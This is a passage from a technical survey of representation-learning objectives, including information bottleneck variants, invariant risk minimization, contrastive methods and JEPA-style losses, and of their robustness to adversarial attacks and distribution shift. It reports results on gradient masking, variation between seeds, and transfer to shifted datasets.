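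In the third failure, the method works for some reason other than its stated target. Evidence for this comes from changing the target and finding that the network does as well or better, as happened when PolarReg dropped independence. More accurate estimates and longer training cannot fix this failure, because they would bring the network closer to a representation that its developers might have good reason to avoid.

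These comparisons mostly use accuracy on familiar kinds of data to evaluate a target. A developer might accept accuracy one percentage point lower if meeting the target exactly made errors in a new hospital easier to predict. The PolarReg ablation measured the accuracy lost by enforcing the Gaussian more strictly, but not whether doing so made the network more predictable under distribution shift.

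## Does compressing a representation make it robust?

The information bottleneck trains a network to keep what predicts the label and discard everything else about the input. If the network has discarded the background of a photograph, its answer should not change when the photograph is taken on a different farm or when an attacker edits the grass. Researchers add noise to the representation so that training can reduce its mutual information with the input. The resulting classifiers looked very robust in early tests, but much less so under stronger attacks.

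### The bottleneck and its trainable forms

For an input X, a label Y and a representation Z, the objective is to maximize

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X)$$

The first term rewards information about the label. The second penalizes all information about the input, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With ten equally common classes, the label carries 3.32 bits, so the ideal representation contains 3.32 bits about the image, all of them about its class. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, calls this the minimum necessary information.

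Nobody can compute these terms exactly for photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds. In their method, known as VIB, the encoder turns each image x into a Gaussian cloud p(z|x), and a classifier q receives a random point z from that cloud. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big]+\beta\,D\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

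The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the KL divergence between the image's cloud and a reference cloud r, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate and is the same for all images. The average of this divergence is an upper limit on I(Z;X). In one coordinate, the divergence is 5.5 bits for a narrow cloud at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.2 bits for a wider one at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cloud identical to the reference has zero divergence and carries no information about the image. When Alemi and colleagues raised β above about 0.01 on handwritten digits, the representation held fewer than 3.32 bits and the error rate rose sharply.

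VIB also charges for the bits that identify the class. Suppose every sheep has a cloud centred at 2 and every lorry a cloud centred at −2, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each image then costs 2.9 bits, although its cloud reveals nothing beyond its class. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, or CEB, charges only for the residual information I(X;Z|Y), which is what the representation reveals about the image once we know the class:

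$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big]+e^{-\rho}\,D\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z\mid y)\big)$$

Each class now has its own learned reference cloud q(z|y), so the sheep and lorries above add nothing to the penalty. The penalty's weight falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.007 at ρ = 5, so lower values of ρ mean stronger compression. For large image classifiers, *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) uses a version in which all clouds have the same fixed width and the penalty is half the squared distance between an image's vector and the centre of its class. Strong compression therefore pushes each class towards a single point, which is the neural collapse that MCR2 was designed to avoid.

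### Why less information should mean more robustness

If the residual information is exactly zero, every training photograph of a sheep produces the same cloud, whether the sheep stands on grass or on rock. The distribution of sheep vectors then stays the same even if the proportion of sheep standing on rock changes. This satisfies the condition Zhou and colleagues gave for a classifier's error to stay the same. An exactly optimal coding value doesn't guarantee that this condition is met.

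The guarantee covers only kinds of image that occurred in training, and a residual close to zero isn't enough. When the background is misleading in 1% of images, the background encoder that nearly satisfied MCR2 has 0.08 bits of residual information and captures 0.92 of the 1 bit needed to tell sheep from goats. It therefore nearly satisfies the bottleneck too, but it fails after a reversal.

The argument that compression protects against adversarial attacks is less formal, and Fischer presents it as a hypothesis. A compressed representation should weight each feature in proportion to how well it predicts the label, so an attacker who relies on a fragile, barely useful feature has to change it a lot and may exceed the permitted limit. Alemi and colleagues add that noise in the representation makes it harder for small changes to affect the prediction. For example, if an image's cloud has a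 standard deviation of 1 and an attacker moves its centre by 0.1, the probability of any prediction changes by at most 4 percentage points.

But a tiny change to the pixels might move the centre by 5 instead of 0.1. Both losses are averages over training images, and neither limits how far the centre moves when someone alters an image.

### The original results

Alemi and colleagues attached a VIB layer to a trained ImageNet network. With β at 0.01, the network used about 45 bits per image and was 80.12% accurate, compared with over 10,000 bits and 78.87% accuracy with β at zero. They then altered 30 images to make the network label them "soccer ball". This always worked on the ordinary networks but worked on only 17 of the 30 images with the VIB network, and the alterations had to be almost seven times as large as for an otherwise similar network without the bottleneck. For the other 13 images,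 the attack still changed the label, but not to "soccer ball".

Fischer trained 60 classifiers on small pictures of clothing. One strong attack fooled the ordinary classifiers every time, but fooled the CEB classifiers with ρ = 0 only 35.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a CEB network withstood most attacks better than a well-known network that used adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The CEB network was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 97.5% compared with 87.3%.

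Fischer and Alemi found the same pattern in a larger study. When they limited the overall size of the alteration, many CEB networks kept over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66% for an ordinary network and 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had trained against a different attack, which limits the change to each pixel. Many CEB networks beat it even on that attack, without having seen an attacked image in training. If these results were right, developers would have a defence that doesn't reduce accuracy or require them to know the attack in advance.

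### How a network can look robust without being robust

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the network's answer worse. The fast gradient sign attack takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps from a random starting point and stays within a fixed distance of the original image.

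If the loss is almost flat around an image, the gradient gives little information about where errors lie, so an attack may fail even though a harmful alteration exists within the limit. When 10% of starting points lead to such an alteration, an attack with one start finds it 10% of the time, and one with 50 starts finds it 99.5% of the time. A researcher who runs only the one-start attack would conclude that the network is highly robust.

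This is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, and many proposed defences turned out to depend on it, according to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. One of the four doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients are unlikely to inflate measured robustness, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025).

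### Stronger attacks on bottleneck models

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues, 2021) tested VIB and CEB for gradient masking.

They first trained ten VIB networks per setting on handwritten digits. Under the one-step attack, these were much more accurate than ordinary networks, but the attack had missed some alterations that would have worked. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can then beat random guessing, at 10%. Some VIB networks still scored above 10% when changes of this size were allowed.

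They then ran PGD with 40 steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.2. The VIB networks' accuracy fell to zero as they increased the number of random restarts. With a limit of 0.1, enough restarts made the VIB networks less accurate than the ordinary networks.

On CIFAR-10, PGD with one start again gave an implausible result, with some undefended networks scoring above the 45.8% previously reported for an adversarially trained network. Korshunova and colleagues therefore combined two attacks from AutoAttack with a third that tries different target classes, each with 5 or 10 restarts and at least 100 steps. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Under this combination, ordinary networks had zero accuracy and the best CEB network, with ρ = 2, had 15.8% accuracy.

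The best network's 15.8% accuracy under attack is higher than usual for a network without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all such networks to below 10%. But 15.8% may be an overestimate, because all three of Korshunova and colleagues' attacks follow gradients, and the loss around the best network's images was unusually flat.

Fischer had anticipated the objection and tested the CEB network on images altered to fool two other networks. These images fooled it less often than direct attacks did. Since making them took no gradients through the CEB network, he concluded that masking didn't explain its robustness. This is weak evidence, because images designed to fool one network often fail on another, and their failure doesn't rule out other images that would succeed. Korshunova and colleagues tested a smaller network than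 Fischer's, but they found masking in both types of bottleneck and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness.

### Different seeds, different robustness

The 15.8% was the best result among networks that differed in compression strength and seed. Korshunova and colleagues trained networks with ten seeds for each CIFAR-10 setting, and called the variance in robust accuracy between seeds excessive. All the networks they compared were over 90% accurate on unaltered images, so ordinary accuracy did little to predict these differences. They had already excluded runs that ended at chance level, most of which had the strongest compression.

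They could not identify the cause of the variation. Some networks may have started from unfavorable weights, and bottleneck objectives are hard to optimize. Part of it may also come from the attacks, which could have found weaknesses in some networks and missed them in others.

Fischer and Alemi had similar trouble with training. They trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10 with ρ from −1 to 5, and all eight with ρ below 1 had only chance accuracy. They attribute this to the networks being too small for such strong compression. Robustness also depended on batch normalization, a standard component that rescales values within each batch and is not part of the objective. CEB networks that used it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the per-pixel attack, so they removed it.

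For predicting behaviour, this is a worse problem than the low average, because a developer who knows the objective, the compression strength and the accuracy on familiar images still can't predict how robust a particular network will be.

### One bit would be enough

Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem simple enough to see what an ideal bottleneck should do. Each example has two features and belongs to one of two equally common classes:

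| Feature | Positive class | Negative class |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always between 0 and 10 | Always between −10 and 0 |
| Second | Between 0 and 1 in 90% of cases, otherwise between −1 and 0 | Between −1 and 0 in 90% of cases, otherwise between 0 and 1 |

The sign of the first feature always gives the right answer, so the ideal representation contains one bit and ignores the second feature. The first feature is usually far from zero, which makes its sign hard to flip, while the second is always within 1 of zero.

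The trained VIB classifier used both features, so an attacker could cause errors by adding 1 to or subtracting 1 from the second one. For example, a classifier might add the two features and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. An input of (0.1, 0.5) has a total of 0.6, but if the attacker lowers the second feature by 1, the total becomes −0.4 and the classifier wrongly answers "negative".

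The network didn't learn what the stated objective described, even though the data weren't complicated images and the intended solution was obvious. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm, the approximations in the loss or the conflict between the loss's two parts may be responsible, and they don't rule out other causes.

Compression did help on a second problem, where one feature matched the label 95% of the time and 100 others were each only weakly related to the label but easy for an attacker to shift. The VIB classifier was more robust than an ordinary linear one, apparently because it relied more on the strong feature. This advantage appeared when the classifier averaged over random points from each cloud, but disappeared when it used the cloud's centre.

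### Later bottleneck defences

Some researchers have continued to use weaker tests. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) mentions the problem of masked gradients, but its main comparison uses the one-step attack and 20-step PGD. On handwritten digits, plain VIB kept 41.8% accuracy under PGD, the paper's improved version kept 53.7%, and adversarial training kept 69.8%. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 4.0%, 14.1% and 41.9%. Both versions of the bottleneck were therefore less accurate than adversarial training, even on a test that may have overstated their robustness. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still treats adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence.

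*The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that discourages the classifier from being overconfident. They compared their method with VIB and CEB on ImageNet and film reviews, with five runs per setting, and trained every bottleneck on top of a frozen network. All three bottlenecks usually lowered accuracy on unaltered data and improved resistance to adversarial attacks. The image attacks were the one-step attack and the stronger optimization attack that Alemi and colleagues had used. Both rely on gradients, and neither is a substitute for AutoAttack. The film-review results are less open to this objection because the text attacks change spellings or replace words with synonyms, and don't need gradients. These are among the few results on language, but they come from a review classifier, not a model that generates text.

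*IBNorm* (Zou and Zhou, 2025) applies the idea to GPT-2 and LLaMA language models by squeezing each layer's activations towards their mean before the usual normalization step. Zou and Zhou cite earlier links between compression and robustness, but their headline results are benchmark scores, which don't measure resistance to attack. It is also unclear how much the method compresses. The simplest of its three versions divides every activation's distance from the mean by the same number, and the normalization that follows exactly undoes this.

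### Natural shift: the bottleneck with and without invariance

Masked gradients can't explain results on a fixed set of unusual images, because nobody uses the network's gradients to create them. Fischer and Alemi tested ImageNet networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. For their largest network, the best form of CEB reduced the average error from 45.5% to 41.4%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because image classifiers mislabel them, the error fell from 84.6% to 81.8%. These gains are modest, but they appeared for every architecture Fischer and Alemi tried. Error on ordinary test images also fell, from 20.7% to 19.1%, so some of the improvement may come from the network classifying all images better.

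Corrupting an image doesn't usually reverse the relationship between an animal and its background. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues studied spurious features directly in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They combined compression with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires one classifier to be optimal in every training environment.

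Suppose an animal's shape is 1 for sheep and −1 for goats, and the greenness of the background is 1 for grass and −1 for rock. The two agree 90% of the time. A classifier adds the shape to half the greenness and answers "sheep" if the total is positive. The possible totals are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and all give the right answer. If we count only errors, this classifier satisfies IRM, since no other classifier makes fewer errors on any farm. But if a sheep later stands on a background with a greenness of −3, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the classifier labels it a goat.

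Compression removes this weakness because shape alone carries 1 bit and predicts the label as well as the classifier's total, which carries 1.47 bits. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in a linear model of this kind, minimizing the entropy of the output gives a classifier whose error stays as low as possible however the backgrounds change, a guarantee that ordinary training and IRM lack.

The proof assumes support overlap, meaning that the shapes in the new setting lie within the range of shapes seen in training, though the backgrounds don't have to. Without this assumption, no algorithm can have the guarantee. If every sheep in training has a woolliness between 1 and 3 and every goat one between −3 and −1, any dividing line between −1 and 1 fits the data, so the data don't determine the label of an animal with a woolliness of 0.5. The proof also assumes that the shape contains all the information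 in the image about the label, and that in training the background is a linear function of the shape features plus noise.

If the shape doesn't contain all that information, compression can favour the wrong feature. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on whether two binary features differ, with some noise. If the noise flips the label 20% of the time and a spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time in training, the bottleneck keeps the spurious feature, which takes 1 bit to store, over the two genuine features, which take 2. A network could instead compare the genuine features and store only the result, which also takes 1 bit, but the spurious feature would still predict the label better. IRM can exclude the spurious feature if its reliability varies between environments. Since developers rarely know which situation they are in, Ahuja and colleagues recommend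 combining IRM with the bottleneck.

Their experiments only partly support this advice. These are the accuracies in new environments:

| Test | Ordinary training | Compression | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, clean labels | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Wild animals (Terra Incognita) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
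| Everyday objects (COCO) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on digits fit the theory. With clean labels, the digit's shape determines the answer, and the gain comes from compression. With noisy labels, colour adds information in training, and compression alone only brings the network back to guessing between two classes. On the two photograph datasets, compression alone did best, and adding IRM made it worse. The combination was also unreliable on a simulated version of the animal-and-background problem, where it made no errors with three training environments but was wrong 43% of the time with six, compared with 2% for compression alone. Ahuja and colleagues think better tuning would help on COCO. Their practical method also penalizes variance, which is only an upper bound on the entropy in the theorem.

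All of these theorems apply to inputs that are linear mixtures of the hidden features. Photographs mix features in a much more complicated way, which a network would first have to undo. The identifiability theorem for Gaussian embeddings would leave exactly the linear mixture that Ahuja and colleagues need, but it doesn't apply if the background is correlated with the animal in the encoder's training images.

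## How models trained on different objectives compare under distribution shift

To measure what an objective contributes, researchers need to change the objective and keep the data, architecture and amount of computation the same. Otherwise a network may do better in a new setting because it trained on more images or for longer. Researchers also need to test the network in the new setting with the classifier they fitted on data from the original one. A hospital that buys a finished model gets that classifier with it, so refitting the classifier on the hospital's own labels could hide a failure.

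### Contrastive training with and without compression

*Compressive Visual Representations* (Lee, Arnab et al., 2021) came close to meeting these conditions. It added the conditional entropy bottleneck to two methods that learn from pairs of views without labels. One was SimCLR, which uses the InfoNCE loss, and the other was BYOL, which trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The second view of a photograph took the place of the label, so the bottleneck penalized the network for keeping information from one view that the other didn't share. For example, it would penalize keeping a fence post that appears in only one of two crops, but not a sheep that appears in both.

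Every network was a ResNet-50 that made 1,000 passes through ImageNet with the same image alterations. Compression added no weights to SimCLR and a few small layers to BYOL, so the comparison is almost fully matched. The researchers fitted a linear probe on ordinary ImageNet photographs and ran it unchanged on seven shifted test sets. These are the average accuracies over three training runs:

| Test images | SimCLR | SimCLR, compressed | BYOL | BYOL, compressed |
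|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 70.7% | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-v2) | 57.7% | 58.7% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 35.0% | 36.8% | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| Other visual styles (ImageNet-R) | 18.3% | 19.6% | 24.4% | 25.8% |
| Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds (ObjectNet) | 18.7% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 63.8% | 64.7% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
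| Video frames (YouTube-BB) | 57.3% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 63.6% |
| Photographs chosen for being hard (ImageNet-A) | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Compression helped in all 14 shifted comparisons. The average gain was 1.3 percentage points for SimCLR and 2.0 for BYOL, slightly more than the gains on ordinary photographs. But switching from uncompressed SimCLR to uncompressed BYOL gained 4.4 points on average. Uncompressed BYOL also beat compressed SimCLR on every shifted test set, so the choice of basic method mattered more than the compression term.

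Some of the gain comes from noise rather than compression. The method needs a noisy representation, so Lee and colleagues also trained a SimCLR network with the noise but no penalty on information. In these shorter runs of 300 passes through the training data, accuracy on corrupted images was 32.9% for plain SimCLR, 35.8% with noise alone and 36.7% with noise and compression. Noise produced about three quarters of the gain on corrupted images and a little over half of the average gain across the seven test sets. Noise alone didn't help on images in other visual styles. Raising the penalty by half reduced the average improvement, and doubling it made training collapse.

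Lee and colleagues suggest that compression makes the encoder smoother, so that a small change to an image changes its vector only a little. Lowering the penalty makes the noisy vectors of two views more alike, but this limits the encoder's sensitivity only between the pairs used in training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's output could still change abruptly elsewhere. The penalty also doesn't discourage the encoder from relying on a background that both views share.

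### LeJEPA against contrastive and self-matching methods

Klindt and colleagues compared SIGReg with InfoNCE and with VICReg, which penalizes unequal variances and covariance, in simulations that used the same data and type of encoder for all three. With 16 hidden variables, a linear fit recovered the variables almost perfectly from all three representations. With 128, SIGReg and VICReg still had an R² above 0.999, but InfoNCE's fell to 0.57.

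Klindt and colleagues attribute this drop to an implementation choice. Their version of InfoNCE scored the similarity of two vectors as e raised to minus their squared distance. With 64 variables, the squared distance between unrelated inputs averages about 128, and e⁻¹²⁸ is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The network then has nothing to learn from. A wider similarity function might have avoided this, so the result isn't evidence against contrastive objectives in general. When the researchers changed the distribution of the hidden variables, all three methods worked best with Gaussian variables, but SIGReg and InfoNCE performed better than VICReg with variables that often took extreme values.

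The same researchers also compared real image encoders on ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations of ImageNet photographs. They trained LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT with the same architecture, images, code and schedule. DINO, like BYOL, trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, and iBOT is a related method. The researchers then used linear probes to detect annotated properties such as pose, colour and background. Over the nine properties with enough examples, average accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA, 62.8% for iBOT and 58.9% for DINO, compared with 50% for guessing. LeJEPA also outperformed two later versions of DINO trained on at least a hundred times as many images.

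The way the researchers reduced each representation to 64 numbers may have favoured LeJEPA. They used its 64-number projector output but compressed the other networks' 768 numbers to 64, which discarded more of their information. The photographs also came from ordinary ImageNet, so the comparison does not test distribution shift. A better score here does not imply robustness either, because LeJEPA's representation made the background slightly easier to detect than DINO's did (59.4% against 55.9%), and a classifier could misuse that information.

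Das and Chaudhari report how well representations learned on ImageNet transfer to other datasets. All the networks below have the same basic architecture (ViT-B/16) and trained on ImageNet, but for different lengths of time. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, and PolarReg is Das and Chaudhari's replacement for SIGReg. They took the MoCo v3 and DINO scores from another paper, so other details of training may differ too. The last two columns are averages of the published accuracies:

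| Method | Passes through ImageNet | ImageNet | Seven photograph datasets | Five other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 300 | 76.7% | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| DINO | 400 | 78.2% | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| LeJEPA | 100 | 72.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| PolarReg | 100 | 75.5% | 79.7% | 79.0% |
| PolarReg | 400 | 76.7% | 82.1% | 79.2% |

The ranking on ImageNet was a poor guide to performance on more distant domains. DINO did best on the photograph datasets, which include aircraft, cars, flowers and pets, mainly because it led by nearly 6 points on both aircraft and cars. LeJEPA was also 6 points behind DINO on ImageNet, but their averages were almost equal across textures, galaxies, aerial scenes, retina images and abdominal CT scans. Individual results still differed. LeJEPA scored 95.8% on CT scans and DINO 91.7%, while DINO did better on a separate chest X-ray test.

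But the researchers fitted a new linear classifier on each dataset's labels. The scores therefore measure how much useful information the representation contains about galaxies or retinas, not whether an existing classifier would still work after a shift. Even the background encoder in Zhou and colleagues' model would pass this kind of test.

### CRATE depends on the choice of baseline

How far CRATE trails a standard vision transformer depends on whether the two are matched by number of weights or by size class. CRATE-Base scored 70.8%, within 1.6 points of a standard vision transformer with about as many weights. Yang and colleagues compare it with ViT-B/16, the standard model of the corresponding size class, which scored 84.0%, or 13.2 points higher. In each layer of ViT-B/16, the multilayer perceptron has eight times as many weights as CRATE's sparsification stage.

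Both comparisons use ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether a layer derived from a coding-rate objective is more robust, or fails more predictably, than a standard one. A direct test would run weight-matched versions of both layers on the shifted datasets that Lee and colleagues used. The Waterbirds experiment tested MCR2 under shift, but without a comparison network.

### One objective, two kinds of image

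In one experiment, changing the type of input had a far larger effect under shift than any change of objective above. Das and Chaudhari used PolarReg to train one encoder on colour images and another on depth images, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface. The images came from 18 computer-generated scenes. Both encoders had the same architecture and settings and trained on daytime images alone. Linear classifiers, also fitted on daytime images, then had to name the scene:

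| Input images | Classifier fitted on | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour vectors | 95.9% | 30.3% |
| Depth | Depth vectors | 79.3% | 71.6% |
| Depth | Colour vectors | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Depth, with the vectors rotated | Colour vectors | 75.1% | 68.5% |

The colour model lost 65.6 points at night and the depth model lost 7.7. A developer who chose by daytime accuracy would have picked the colour model, which was much worse at night. Someone who knew that a depth sensor doesn't depend on light could have predicted the difference, but knowing the training objective would not have helped, because it was the same for both encoders.

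The last row helps locate the failure. A rotation fitted on 8,192 unlabelled pairs of daytime colour and depth images let the colour classifier use the depth encoder's vectors. With these vectors, it was 68.5% accurate at night, more than twice its accuracy with the colour encoder. So the classifier could still recognize the scenes at night given suitable vectors, and the main problem was where the colour encoder placed dark images. PolarReg specifies the overall distribution of the training vectors, but not where the vector of a dark street should go.

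The rotation also suggests that separately trained encoders can arrange the same scenes in nearly the same way, as we might hope from the identifiability theorems. But Das and Chaudhari didn't repeat the experiment with another objective, so we don't know whether PolarReg is responsible for this agreement, or whether training on another objective would have worked better in darkness. Only five of the 18 scenes had night images, which may have affected the size of both drops. Both encoders were tested on the same night scenes, though, so this is unlikely to explain most of the difference between them.

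### Representation losses in language models

*LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) applies the JEPA idea to language models. It keeps the next-token loss and adds a loss on paired texts, such as an English description and the code it describes. The added loss trains the model to predict the embedding of one text from that of the other.

According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), the method significantly improved on ordinary fine-tuning for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on NL-RX (turning descriptions into search patterns), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Spider (database queries). Comparing two ways of fine-tuning the same model controls for its architecture and earlier training, but not necessarily for computation, because the extra loss requires extra embeddings. The results measure accuracy gains on particular tasks, not how much accuracy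 a model loses when the kind of text changes. The survey also notes that the method depends on naturally paired data, which most text lacks.

The embedding loss can't simply replace next-token prediction. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) explains that a model trained to predict one embedding with the least squared error will average over the possible continuations. Suppose a missing word is equally likely to be "sheep", with an embedding of (1, 0), or "goat", with an embedding of (0, 1). Predicting either word's embedding gives an average squared error of 1, while predicting (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5. The loss is therefore lowest for a vector that belongs to neither word. A next-token model avoids this problem because it can give each word a probability of one half. In LLM-JEPA, the next-token loss handles this ambiguity, and the paired texts have no missing words to guess.

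Later methods also keep some form of token prediction. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) adds an embedding loss to a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. *ER-JEPA* (2026) extends LLM-JEPA by replaying earlier training examples. Replay gives the model more training on predicting both tokens and embeddings, so any improvement over LLM-JEPA may not come from the representation objective.

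Other work addresses different questions. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) aims to learn more from a given amount of text. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) includes a controlled comparison with a text encoder trained on masked words alone, but focuses on the geometry of the representation. A model can use data more efficiently or have a tidier representation geometry without being more reliable on an unfamiliar kind of text.

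The evidence on white-box language models is even weaker. Yang and colleagues compared CRATE-α with GPT-2, but they didn't match the models' training length or test them under distribution shift.

### Predicting every token or only the answer

The clearest result for language models under distribution shift comes from comparing two losses on outputs, neither of which includes a representation objective. Zhang and Chen (2026) studied whether small transformers can combine facts in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A model that has learned "Anna's mother is Beth" and "Beth's birthplace is Cork" should be able to complete "Anna's mother's birthplace is" without writing out Beth's name.

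The experiment used an artificial world with two separate groups of 500 entities. The training data contained all 5,000 single facts about each group, plus 10,000 sentences combining facts about the first group only. The out-of-distribution questions required the model to combine facts about the second group, which it had seen only individually in training.

The next-token loss trained the model to predict every token after the first, while the answer-only loss trained it to predict only the answer. For each seed, the two versions had the same architecture and saw the same sentences in the same order for 3,000 passes.

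A standard eight-layer transformer and two existing designs that reuse their layers never answered more than 1.2% of the unfamiliar questions under either loss. Zhang and Chen therefore designed networks, called Baton, that run the same layers twice. The first pass finds the intermediate entity (Beth) and hands it to the second pass in the form of an ordinary token embedding. The most successful version under next-token training gave these results at the end of training:

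| Training target | Average accuracy on unfamiliar questions | Range over six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 99% | 96–100% |
| Every token | 49% | 14–86% |

Next-token training produced lower accuracy than answer-only training for every seed, and its results varied far more between seeds. The next-token models did learn to combine the facts, since their accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% before declining. When the researchers used rotary position encoding, a different way of representing word order, answer-only accuracy also declined in most runs and ended at an average of 82%. Next-token accuracy averaged 35% and was at least 10 points lower than answer-only accuracy in five of the six seeds.

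Zhang and Chen tested whether the extra tokens caused the decline. After "Anna's mother's", the next word could be any of the ten relations recorded for Beth, but the training sentences contain only some of them, so a model can lower its loss by memorizing which ones. Replacing each sampled word with the full set of training frequencies, which removes the randomness of individual examples, raised the final average to 73%. Replacing it with frequencies that treat all entities alike, which removes the benefit of memorizing, gave only 58%. But when they kept these even frequencies for single facts and dropped all targets except the answer from the combined sentences, accuracy stayed at 99–100%. The extra targets in the combined sentences therefore caused the decline in this version, though they don't know how.

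At the end of training, the models' internal vectors from the first pass still identified the right intermediate entity for at least 78% of the unfamiliar questions in every next-token run, including those with altered targets. The models also still recalled every individual fact about the second group. Supplying the correct entity raised accuracy on the combined questions by at most 18 points. Most of the failure therefore arose in the second step, after the network had represented the information it needed. An objective that guaranteed a correct representation of the intermediate entity would not have prevented it.

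The models had only a few million weights, and the sentences all followed one fixed format, so the result may not carry over to large language models. Developers of general-purpose models also can't just switch to an answer-only loss, because most text has no single marked answer.

### Accuracy and variation between runs

Lee and colleagues found higher average accuracy under shift, but they don't report how much accuracy varied between their three runs on the shifted test sets. On ordinary ImageNet, compression barely changed the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.1 percentage points. The runs could still differ more under shift. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, accuracy varied just as little between copies of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, but had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

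If Lee and colleagues' networks varied that much, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, as large as many of the gains from compression. Their corruption score probably varies less, because it averages over many kinds of corruption. All 14 results also go in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although the results for each method come from the same few networks and so aren't independent.

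A network's behaviour can also be predictable without being accurate. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, designed networks in which rotating the input rotates the internal vectors in the same way. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the error in predicting the next vector must be equal at every orientation, provided that the world behaves the same way when rotated. After training on a limited range of orientations, these networks' error at the worst unseen orientation was 1.00 times their error at familiar ones. For larger networks without this design, it was typically 12.7 times as large in two dimensions and 17.2 times in three.

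Wang trained both kinds of network in the same way, including VICReg's penalty on the representation, so the difference came from the architecture rather than the representation objective. Showing the ordinary networks rotated examples during training reduced their ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. The rotation-respecting network's performance at a new orientation was easy to forecast but only moderate. Its error in three dimensions was 0.43, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

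PolarReg offers a different kind of predictability because its objective specifies how long the embeddings should be. If training meets the target, about 5% of familiar images will have a 256-number embedding shorter than 14.8, so a developer could set a threshold for flagging unfamiliar images before training starts. Das and Chaudhari tested embedding length as a warning sign on one trained network. A randomly chosen retina image had a shorter embedding than a randomly chosen ImageNet photograph 95% of the time. The figure was 82% for chest X-rays but 50%, no better than chance, for slightly blurred photographs. They didn't run this test on networks trained with other objectives, and a short embedding doesn't by itself mean the classifier will be wrong.

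None of the comparisons above trains the same image network separately with MCR2, LeJEPA, a contrastive loss and cross-entropy, then tests the unchanged classifiers on shifted data with enough seeds to measure both accuracy and its variation. For language, none of the results above shows how adding a representation loss to next-token training affects accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of text, or how much that accuracy varies between seeds.

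## Does the value of the training loss forecast performance?

Researchers can test predictability directly by taking a set of trained networks, computing one number for each without labels, and checking whether ranking the networks by that number matches ranking them by accuracy. If the loss from an explicit representation objective reliably gave the same ranking as accuracy, a developer could choose between training runs before collecting any labelled data.

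### Rank correlation

Suppose a developer trains five networks:

| Network | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 84% |
| B | 0.34 | 85% |
| C | 0.41 | 82% |
| D | 0.47 | 78% |
| E | 0.60 | 79% |

Going by the loss, the networks should rank A, B, C, D, E. By accuracy they rank B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each network's two ranks:

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

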